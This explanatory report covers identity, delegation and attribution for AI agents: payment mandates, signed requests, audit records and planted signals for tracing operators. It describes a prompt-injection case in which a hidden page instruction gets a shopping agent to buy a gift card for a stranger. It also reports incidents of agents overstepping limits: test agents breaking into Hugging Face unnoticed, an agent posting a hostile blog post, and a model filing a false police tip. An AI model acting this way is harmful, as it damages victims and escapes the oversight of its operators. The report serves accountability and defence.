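Suppose a hotel manager lets an agent spend up to $200 to replace some broken kettles. The purchase below combines two protocols, Web Bot Auth and AP2. Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing web requests, which Meunier and Major (2026) set out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. AP2 is a payment protocol that Google developed, and its specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

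1. The agent drafts an "open mandate", a statement of what it may buy and on what terms: kettles, at most $200, by Friday. A program that contains no language model shows this to the manager, who signs it. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use it.
2. The agent visits the shop and signs its web requests. Each request carries a signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address where the signer publishes its public keys.
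3. The shop's software fetches the key from that address and checks the signature. If the two match, somebody who holds a key published at that address signed the request.
4. The agent chooses four kettles for $140. The shop signs a statement of the cart and its price. The agent then signs a "closed mandate" for exactly this cart, which contains a hash of the shop's statement.
5. The company that holds the hotel's card details checks the manager's signature and the limit. It then gives the agent a payment credential for this cart, and the closed mandate can travel inside it.
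6. The agent sends the order. The shop checks that the hash matches its own cart and that the cart meets the manager's conditions, and its payment processor collects the $140.
7. The shop and the processor return receipts, each with a reference to the mandate it answers. The parties store them.

Strictly speaking, each stage has two mandates. The shop checks one about the goods, and the payment companies check one about the money. A manager who is at the screen when the cart is ready can approve it directly, without the open mandates. AP2 also accepts a trusted agent provider's signature in place of the user's, but the evidence is then only as reliable as the provider's knowledge of what the user approved.

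According to Meunier and Major, the signed web request does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. In its simplest form, the signature covers the shop's address but not the content of the order. Someone who captured the request could therefore reuse the signature on a different order at the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends expiry within 24 hours. Signers can choose to cover more of the request. The mandates protect the order itself, because changing four kettles to forty would change the hash and the shop's check would fail.

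AP2 treats a shopping agent as a possible attacker because nobody can rely on a language model to follow instructions. The manager therefore approves the limits on a screen the model does not control, and ordinary software has to carry out every check.

If the hotel has an account at the shop, the agent may also need permission to use it. OAuth, a standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, lets a person give a program limited access without revealing a password. The program receives a token to attach to its requests. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an "on-behalf-of" version for agents, in which the token names the manager and the agent separately. The shop's log would then show that the agent changed an order on the manager's behalf.

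Web Bot Auth leaves the shop to decide whether an agent deserves any trust. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, shops can use the protocol to recognise agents that Visa has approved and tell them apart from malicious bots. This approval is a kind of certification, in Chan and colleagues' terms, and does not by itself prove that the hotel wanted these kettles.

### Passing on $50

Suppose the first agent keeps $150 for the kettles and gives the remaining $50 to a second agent, which specialises in cleaning products, to buy descaler. AP2's current version does not cover handovers like this. The manager could sign a separate $50 mandate containing the second agent's key, but would have to do this for every subtask.

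OAuth is not designed for long chains either. Otsuka and colleagues find that it handles one handover well but has no production-ready way to trace authority through several. Prakash (*AIP*, 2026) adds that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow it. The first agent could not write "$50, descaler only" on its own token and pass it on.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol allows this. It uses a token to which each participant adds a signed block:

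- The manager's block sets a ceiling of $200, the permitted goods, an expiry date and the largest number of handovers.
- The first agent's block names the second agent, reduces the ceiling to $50 and the goods to descaler, and gives the reason for the handover.
- If the second agent brings in a third, its block can offer $20 but not $60, because anyone who checks the token will reject a block that grants more than the one before it.
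- The agent that does the work can add a last block with the cost and a hash of the result.

The manager sets the initial allowed actions, and the check requires that neither of the two handovers add to the actions allowed just before it. The second agent cannot get around its limit by deleting the first agent's block, because the signatures link each block to those before it.

Prakash built working versions of the protocol, and all 600 attacks he tried on them failed. In a test with several agents running on a Gemini model, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the total time, so speed is no obstacle. The attack results are weaker evidence, because the protocol's designer also chose the attacks.

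Even if each agent passes on a smaller limit than it received, total spending can exceed the original limit. The first agent could give five helpers $50 each, well below the $200 limit, but together they could spend $250. One helper could also show the same $50 token to two shops at once. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total and set money aside before each purchase. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from a company that offers such a system, that two simultaneous requests can read the same balance and together exceed the limit. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless the previous one has been rejected, but a hijacked agent might ignore that rule. The company that holds the card details is better placed to enforce the total if all the payments go through it.

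Permissions are also harder to compare than dollars. A shop can see that $50 is less than $200, but one company's "manage orders" may be broader or narrower than another's "buy supplies". Otsuka and colleagues say services have no shared vocabulary for comparing them, so their software cannot reliably reject a handover that widens a permission.

The manager may also cancel the order. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a delegated agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan. The second agent may then still hold a token that looks valid. A short expiry time limits the damage, and shops can check a current list of withdrawn permissions. Shutting down every agent further along the chain could interrupt other work, because the second agent may also be buying descaler for another hotel. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA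 that withdraws one link and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent chain of authorisation supports it.

### Adoption and standards in late 2026

OAuth is already in use across the web, but many services for agents lack basic checks. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offered tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. The scan found that none of the servers had authentication. MCP has since added OAuth as an option. Meta and the software company Sierra are building a Personal Agent Protocol on OAuth with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Customers would choose whether an agent can only read their account or also make changes. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* reports that the partners had not yet published a first specification and that payments might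 come later.

Web Bot Auth is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is meant to let a website verify which service sent a request without taking the sender's word for it, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). At the end of 2025, only one of 30 prominent agents signed its requests. OpenAI's Dots agent signs requests from the cloud but not when it works through the customer's own computer, and Meta's Muse does not identify itself at all, according to Maynard's *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, lists more than 800 known bots and agents and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. Listed agents do not necessarily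 sign every request.

AP2 has reached fewer users. *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar that was last checked in July 2026, describes the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to an industry association for open standards, which may make competitors more willing to use it.

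Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. In July 2026, Payment Expert (2026) quoted a speaker on Visa's programme who cited "a couple of marquee merchants" in Europe that had fully integrated it. Cloudflare and Akamai support the protocol, so shops that use their services may find it easier to adopt. In November, Visa (2026) opened a broader testing programme, Agentic Ready, to shops and payment companies. More than 140 participants joined the 175 or more card issuers already taking part in 45 markets. These figures count companies preparing for agents' payments, not purchases by agents or shops using the protocol. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that the payment company Worldline completed live purchases by agents in several European countries in the summer of 2026.

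Standards bodies are working on several parts of the problem. Besides Web Bot Auth, the IETF has received drafts on agent credentials and delegation. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the most comprehensive of these in April 2026, its security section still read "TODO". In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper that covers authentication, authorisation, proof of who did what, protection against malicious instructions, and governance, but it did not yet include guidance for companies on implementing them. Also in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards.

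One FIDO Alliance group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how users delegate actions to agents. Another, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, works on payments and uses AP2 as a starting point. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind card payment specifications, invited comments on its own framework until September 30.

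Much of this work overlaps, and a shop may have to support several schemes before one becomes dominant. In August 2026, a study funded by the Australian government still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*).

### What an auditor needs

Suppose the hotel says six months later that it never ordered the kettles or the descaler. An auditor would need records from several parties.

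| Record | What the auditor can check | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's signed limits | Who authorised the purchases, for what and up to how much | The first agent's operator, the shop and the payment companies |
| Each handover, with names, keys, limits, reason and time | Which agents took part and whether each limit was narrower than the last | The agents' operators and whoever checked the token |
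| The signed web request, the public key and the time of the check | Which service sent the order | The shop |
| The signed cart and closed mandates | What the agent agreed to buy | The shop, the agent's operator and the payment companies |
| Receipts | Whether the shop and processor accepted the order | The same parties |
| Withdrawn permissions, with times | Whether the authority was still in force | Whoever issued the permission |
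| The agent's activity log, model version, instructions and any human approvals | What led the agent to place the order | The operator or the provider |

AP2 specifies how the auditor can check the purchase itself. The auditor recalculates the hash of the signed cart, compares it with the one in the mandate, checks the cart against the manager's limits, and confirms that the receipts refer to these mandates. If everything matches, the hotel will find it hard to deny authorising the purchase. The procedure works only if somebody has kept the documents, but AP2 does not specify how long the parties must store them or how one party can obtain them from another.

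The shop also has to keep the public key it used to verify the signature. Under Web Bot Auth, a service can replace its keys and remove old ones from the published list, so a shop that stored only the signature might be unable to verify it six months later.

Records from different systems are hard to combine unless they share a reference. Otsuka and colleagues describe this problem for MCP, where each tool may keep its own log and a tool call contains no reference to the consent that justified it. An auditor might find an order at 10:02 and an approval at 9:58 but be unable to show that the approval was for that order. A transaction number that appears in every log would solve much of this problem.

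Prakash's token puts more of the evidence in one place. An auditor can learn from a completed chain who authorised the action, which agents passed it on, what limits applied at each stage, what the result was, and whether anyone independently verified it. However, the last block is optional, and the agent that did the work writes it. Without a receipt from the shop, the auditor has only that agent's claim that the descaler cost $42.

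### Which unit should carry the identity?

All of these records depend on somebody having decided what counts as one agent. In Arbel and colleagues' example of the household with slow internet, a Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. The copies start out identical but acquire different tasks and memories. Some of the other agents no longer exist by the time the investigation begins. Counting the machines involved would not help, because even a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world.

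Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that can have an identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated. Each identity is useful for a different purpose. If a model version keeps ordering the wrong goods, other companies need to know which version it is. If one running copy has picked up malicious instructions, its operator needs to find and stop that copy.

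Chan and colleagues give each instance its own identifier, because two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently. The shop can then block one misbehaving instance without shutting out every customer who uses Claude. But an operator can delete a blocked instance and start a fresh copy with a new identifier. The household's seventeen copies would have seventeen identifiers, although the user tapped "Yes" only once. If two instances pool their memories in a third, the new identifier must point back to both, or their records will seem to end at the merge.

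The principal's authority is a more stable unit for payments and counting. However many copies the hotel's agent makes, they all spend from the same $200. The same unit works for counting the toaster reviews, as long as one person cannot easily register as many principals.

The unit held responsible could also be an AI-run company, which Arbel and colleagues call an A-corp. An AI manager would hold the company's certificate and give limited permissions to other AIs. The company would own the money and computing power they need. Since almost any goal requires such resources, managers would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that each surviving company would eventually act as a single agent with consistent goals, however many AI copies worked inside it. A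 fine on the company would then reduce the resources of the agent that made the decision.

The shop would then not have to count copies. But the claim that incentives would lead A-corps to develop consistent goals is a prediction, and it depends on badly run companies failing. Some would fail only after causing losses they could not pay for. One person could also own fifty A-corps, so counting companies would not show how many independent decision-makers there were. Engineers would still need logs for each copy to find out which one had gone wrong. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough companies to adopt the form voluntarily, and discuss making it compulsory.

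### How the link to a person breaks

Many companies do not give their agents separate credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (passwords for programs) and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If the purchasing firm's twelve agents share one key, the shop can still hold the firm to an order. But the key doesn't show which client the order was for, and the firm cannot cancel the key without stopping all twelve agents.

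An agent with its own credentials may still serve several people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that websites see only the agent, not the people using it. Biometric Update summarises the company's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the store cannot prove which of the four authorised it. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

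Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, responded in November 2026 by proposing Trusted Agent Delegation, which would let sites ask for different degrees of identification. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" already lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The shop could block one of Ezra's clients this way, perhaps without knowing the client's name. It would have to rely on the agent's provider to assign the IDs honestly, and a blocked client might open another account. The proposal's supporters plan to take agent identity to the IETF but have not named their coalition's members.

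Some identity systems never connect the agent to an owner. SPIFFE, which large companies use to give short-lived certificates to running programs, can prove which process is making a request but not on whose behalf. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, agents publish "cards" describing themselves, which no outsider has to confirm. Web Bot Auth traces an agent to a web address, which the operator can abandon and replace. One IETF draft would combine the agent's identity with its owner's in a single credential, but Prakash notes that this works between two parties and does not extend to longer chains.

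Even a complete link to the right person can mislead if somebody hijacks the agent. Suppose a page about kettles contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to buy a $200 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The hotel's agent obeys and signs the order with its own key. Every signature is valid, because the credentials only identify the agent and cannot show whose instructions it is following. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a hash of the model in the agent's identity, so that replacing the model would invalidate the identity. That would not help here, because the hijacking leaves the model unchanged.

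The manager's limits offer better protection. The shop would reject the gift card under a mandate for kettles, but might accept it under one for "hotel supplies up to $200". If the purchase succeeds, the records will trace it to the hotel, which is the victim. The auditor can find out where the instruction came from only if the log includes the page the agent read.

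## How can an unidentified agent be traced to its operator?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. They carried no credentials that led to an owner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, shows how much a victim can learn about an attack without knowing who is behind it. By then the company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, closed the weaknesses the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement. But it did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether a provider hosted that model or the attacker was running an open-weight one.

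The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know this either. It had been testing how well its models could hack. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents are active in its production systems | Unaware that its agents are involved |
| 16 | Announces that it has stopped an AI agent of unknown origin | Still unaware |
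| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | Still does not know who was responsible | Receives an alert about odd activity in its own research systems, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Compares evidence with OpenAI | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | Publicly accepts that there was no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

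So on July 17, OpenAI, which operated the agents, wrote to their victim, Hugging Face, as a worried customer. Three days later, a routine warning connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials in a storage account that the agents had been using at another company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not see the connection until it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

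The Korea Times reports that Hugging Face similarly said it learned of OpenAI's role only in the week of the announcement. OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

### Actions without an account, an account without actions

A victim can see what an agent does to its systems and where the traffic comes from, but not the agent's exchanges with its model or the account that pays for them. The model's provider can look up which account sent a given text to the model, but it often cannot see the e-mails, orders or attacks that follow. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Neither party can close it with its own records alone.

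The gap should have been narrower at OpenAI, which was both the provider and the operator. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was, but OpenAI already had the logs and was not paying attention to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI later gave about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that reviewed the incident. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

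The companies' first public accounts, published five days apart, also differed. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI described a break-in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that made its servers run the attacker's code. Each company had first published the part it could see best, and OpenAI's later report contains both.

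Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases like this one by combining records from platforms, server companies and banks, and by using legal process to obtain records that these organisations won't hand over voluntarily. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and one operator can run many agents at once. If agents cause incidents faster than people can reconstruct them, most will go untraced.

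### Planting a signal

The protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose gives the provider something to search for. Suppose an agent e-mails customers of the kitchenware shop, pretends to be the shop, and asks for their card details. One customer reports it and lets the police answer in her place. The police don't know who runs the agent or whose model it uses. They could proceed as follows:

1. They write a reply that contains a distinctive signal, such as an invented order number, KW-7Q2M-81.
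2. They send it and record when the agent reads it. If the agent answers at 10:02, they might choose a window from 10:00 to 10:04 to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. They send the signal and the window to every provider that takes part in the scheme.
4. Each provider searches the text that its models received in those four minutes.
5. A provider that finds the signal looks up the account behind that session. It can warn the account holder or suspend the account, and it can give the holder's details to the police if they have the necessary legal authority.

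The provider runs the search itself, so the police do not see anyone else's conversations. The provider must also keep the request secret from the operator. Because it searches only the sessions active in the window, the work depends on how many people were using the model at 10:02, not on the size of the archive.

The invented order number enters the model as part of its input, and the provider's records link that input to an account. A watermark, by contrast, is part of the model's output and usually identifies the provider. Tracing the order number requires neither an agent identifier nor the operator's cooperation, but the provider must keep logs and be willing to search them.

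Police or a platform's abuse team can easily plant a signal for an agent that answers messages. If the agent chooses its own targets, they have to guess where it will go next. For example, an agent working through a company's staff list will probably reach the next name, so investigators can leave the signal in that person's mailbox. They also need an alarm that records when the agent reads it. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the signal and they learn nothing, but they don't accuse anyone by mistake.

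The stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case were an accidental signal, because they were long random strings that the agents had read and that appeared on both Hugging Face's side and OpenAI's. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long text can serve this purpose if it is unique within the search window. In principle, Hugging Face could have cancelled a stolen credential and asked every major provider to search for it, without waiting for OpenAI to find it. That would have required a contact at each provider and a rule for answering such requests. OpenAI would also have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so a search might have returned many sessions, all leading back to OpenAI.

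### Signals that survive rewording

Exact codes work very well when they arrive intact. In tests with operators who were not trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had placed in a conversation and every random identifier that reached the model in a hacking exercise. But ordinary software can damage a code on the way. A telephone agent may mishear it, and a browsing agent may shorten a page before passing it to the model. When another language model first extracted the content of web pages, the most durable visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

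For other situations, Chocron and colleagues propose using the meaning or style of a message as the signal. The customer's reply might sound impatient, mention a family event and ask for confirmation twice. A summary or a transcript would probably preserve these properties. Each property is common on its own, so the police would draw several at random from a longer list and keep the selection secret until they sent it to the providers. A program at each provider then estimates which of the selected properties appear in each session. A session counts as a match if it contains a set number of them or more.

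A combination is much rarer than its parts. Suppose each property occurs in 20% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. The probability that a conversation contains at least three of five selected properties is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If the police select nine properties and require six to match, the same calculation gives about 0.3%. The stricter rule produces far fewer false matches but misses the right conversation more often, because the provider's program may fail to recognise some of the properties.

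Chocron and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- **Conversations.** They generated 200,000 synthetic conversations of twelve turns each and used about 180,000 of them to measure false matches. The signals came from a list of 30 writing habits, and a language model rewrote the human side's messages to include them.
- **Web pages.** They rewrote parts of pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, as if an agent were collecting information from them. About 200,000 unaltered pages served for comparison.
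- **Hacking.** An agent built on a small open-weight model tried to solve 15 security puzzles on websites made for the purpose. The researchers hid the signals in the pages it had to read.

| Setting | Properties required | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
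| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The conversation results are the most useful for the scam example, although people in real conversations may write less uniformly than a model imitating them. The hacking results are much less precise because they rest on 150 unmarked sessions, so one false match changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have found some of them partly because it had more text to examine.

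Suppose that 100,000 conversations are active at one provider around 10:02. If the provider requires three of five properties to match, about 1,500 unrelated conversations will qualify, and there is a 96% chance that the scammer's will too. If it requires six of nine, only about 200 unrelated conversations will qualify, but the chance of finding the scammer's falls to 79%. Even then, only about one match in 250 is the right one, so the matches are a shortlist for investigation. Suspending every account on it would punish about 200 innocent customers. Staff could probably narrow the list quickly by looking for conversations about kitchenware and card details.

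A second reply with newly chosen properties would help too. If the errors in the two searches were independent, about 23 unrelated conversations (0.015² × 100,000) would match both times under the looser rule, and the chance of finding the scammer both times would still be 93%. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since someone who writes impatiently at 10:02 may still be doing so at 10:20. If the police asked ten providers of the same size, they would also get ten times as many false matches.

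Recovery falls when operators rewrite or filter what their agents read, although this can also make the agents worse at their tasks.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Nobody has publicly traced the agent that wrote a hostile blog post about the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh to its operator. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the incident to February 11, 2026, and lists the deployer as unknown. The agent ran for six more days before its operator made an anonymous statement. Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog that he found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

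Shambaugh could not trace the agent to a person through its name, MJ Rathbun, its blog or its GitHub account. In his first post on the incident on The Shamblog, he explains that setting up an OpenClaw agent on one's own machine requires no registration. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, required only an unverified X account.

The logs of the agent's activity were scattered. GitHub's public record showed the code request, the attack and a later apology within a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. The operator's various model providers could each have held part of the rest. Outsiders have only GitHub's log, so they cannot check the operator's claim that the agent wrote the post without instructions. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account in place as evidence.

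The operator was also paying little attention. By their own account, they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, and when it reported comments from other people, they usually told it to respond without asking them first. They say they did not read the blog post before it appeared. If the agent had had a verified identity, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact, but the agent could still have published the post unless someone read the draft and stopped it.

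A planted signal might have worked here, because the agent read and answered comments on GitHub. Shambaugh could have included a random code in a reply, and an authorised body could have asked providers to search their logs for it. A provider would have found the code only if its model had read the comment. But the comment was public, so other people's agents might have read it too, and the search would then have returned their accounts as well. Providers also might not agree to search their logs over an insulting blog post.

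Shambaugh wrote at the time that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is impossible in practice, which was true for a volunteer with no legal powers. A court that could demand records from GitHub, the model providers and their payment processors would have had a better chance of identifying the operator, if the operator had used real details somewhere.

### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this kind of behaviour on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions Claude took on real websites during the company's own tests and work. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

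Anthropic's main difficulty was noticing the tip, not identifying who was responsible for it. The company was running its own model, so it knew who was responsible once it found the tip. It must also have had some record of the action, because it reported it months later, but no person or program was looking at that record in July.

In Anthropic's other incidents, the evidence was also in the files before anyone looked for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a review of stored test transcripts found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company later searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

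The protocol of Chocron and colleagues starts with a victim who notices something, so it would have been little help with the police tip. Hugging Face had an intruder to investigate, but the police had no reason to suspect that one more piece of spam came from an AI company's test. Harm that looks minor or ordinary to the victim will come to light only if the provider or operator checks its own logs. Automatic checks would have to run continuously to help the police, because a false lead in a murder case can waste investigators' time within days.

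If the agent had labeled its submission with an identifier, the police could have contacted Anthropic as soon as they doubted the tip, but they would still have had to doubt it first.

### Agents on self-run models

All of this requires a provider with logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model entirely on their own machines. Tracing can still work for an open-weight model if the operator rents access to it from a hosting company, because that company can search its logs just as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

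Running a capable model no longer requires such a company. When commercial providers' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own infrastructure. Hugging Face notes the advantage that none of the attacker's data left its systems. If a criminal did the same, no model provider would have a record of the work.

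Chocron and colleagues expect many malicious operators to keep using hosted models because they are convenient and the most capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets. But an open-weight model only needs to be good enough for the task, and writing a fake product review takes much less skill than hacking a company.

An agent on a self-run model still has to reach the outside world, and other firms may hold records of how it did so:

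| Firm | What its records may show | Why the trail may end there |
|---|---|---|
| Computing firm that rents out servers | Who rented the machine, when, and how they paid | The customer used a false name, or someone else took over the machine |
| Internet provider | Which subscriber had a network address at a given time | Many people share the connection, or the traffic passed through a relay |
| Payment firm | Who paid for the server, the web address or other services | The card was stolen, or somebody else paid |
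| Website or e-mail service | Contact details and login addresses for the agent's account | The operator registered with invented details |

Suppose the shop suspects that an agent wrote fifty of its toaster reviews. It can give investigators the network address and exact time of each review. If the addresses belong to a computing firm, that firm can look up who was renting the machines at those times. The rental payment may then lead to a bank account and a person. At each step, the investigators need a legal order or the cooperation of the firm that holds the records, and they need to get the records before the firm deletes them.

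These records may show who rented a machine, but the computing firm, unlike a model provider with logs, often cannot tell what its customer ran on it. Investigators might therefore identify the operator without being able to show that an AI rather than a person wrote the reviews. To show that, they would need the operator's own files or traces in the reviews themselves.

The Hugging Face attack also shows how customer records can point to the wrong party. The agents used a program hosted by the computing firm Modal as a base for the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the program belonged to a Modal customer who had left it open to the internet without protection. Modal's records would have led investigators to that customer, who had nothing to do with the attack. If the customer had kept records of incoming connections,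 investigators could have traced the attack one step further back. OpenAI (2026) adds that its models passed data through public services, such as websites for sharing text and taking screenshots. Each of these services is another organisation whose records may be missing.

Stricter identity checks by computing firms would make false names harder to use. They would help most with large operations, because most people don't own enough computing power to run thousands of agents at once and would probably have to rent it. The checks would not have identified the operator of the agents at Modal, because the paying customer was genuine but uninvolved. They also would not identify someone who runs a few agents on a home computer, where the only outside records might be those of the internet provider and the websites the agents visit.

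Planted signals can still help in these cases. The alarm that goes off when an agent opens a decoy file can sometimes also record the network address it used, which gives investigators a new lead to pursue with an internet provider or computing firm. If the police later seize a suspect's computer, they can search it for the invented order number, KW-7Q2M-81. Finding that number in the agent's stored conversations would connect the computer to the scam, but the search can only succeed if the operator kept those logs.

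## What has attribution shown in trading, music and software?

Stock markets, the music service Deezer and many software projects already label machine activity as it reaches them, so they can count it without tracing every program to its owner. In trading, the records let regulators reconstruct unusual events and measure who profits from algorithms. But the US system took twelve years to build and leaves out the market where the most famous computer-driven crash began. Deezer's tags show that about half of the new songs on peak days are made by AI, but these songs attract very little genuine listening. In software, developers declare much less AI help than researchers find in the code.

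### The crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by more than 700 points and then sharply rebounded (Fortune, 2015). No news explained the "flash crash". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. They released preliminary findings after twelve days, according to a joint statement published by the SEC (2010), and the full report on September 30. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said that dozens of economists, finance professionals and data specialists had needed four months to assemble and process the data on a few hours of trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC approves national market system to better track trades* (2012).

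The investigators were slow because each exchange kept its own audit trail, and the requirements differed so much that regulators had to merge large amounts of mismatched data. Only the "blue sheet" system identified brokers' customers, according to the SEC's rule-making document (2012). It covered completed trades but not orders that traders had placed and then changed or cancelled, and regulators had to request the data each time.

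The report traced the crash to a computer program that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to the passage quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 900. If other computers then passed contracts rapidly back and forth and volume rose to 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no more investors wanted to buy. Reuters identified the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed.

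In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader living in the UK, with manipulation that it said had also contributed to the crash. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He admitted using an automated trading program, among other techniques, to manipulate the E-mini market from at least January 2009 to April 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v Navinder Singh Sarao*.

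The exchange's records included the account number behind every E-mini trade, so investigators had a way to trace the orders to Sarao. But somebody still had to recognise the pattern as manipulation and work out how much it had affected prices. The law firm Hagens Berman says a whistleblower it represented prompted the cases. Economists who later studied the whole order book think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash.

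### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The crash strengthened the case for a single record of US stock market activity. In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It had to cover every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed shares and share options across all US markets, and identify the brokers that handled each order (SEC, 2012). A regulator should be able to follow one order as brokers split it, send the pieces to different exchanges and cancel some of them.

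According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC approved a plan for the system in 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA reported in July 2024 that it was complete. The system recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the 58 billion projected in the 2016 plan. The SEC had expected running costs of about $56 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million.

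Before the trail was complete, SEC staff used it to study the January 2021 trading frenzy in shares of the video game retailer GameStop. They found that the number of accounts trading the shares on a single day had risen from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000 during the month. Nobody could have counted accounts across all brokers that quickly from blue sheets, though the staff still did not publish their report until October.

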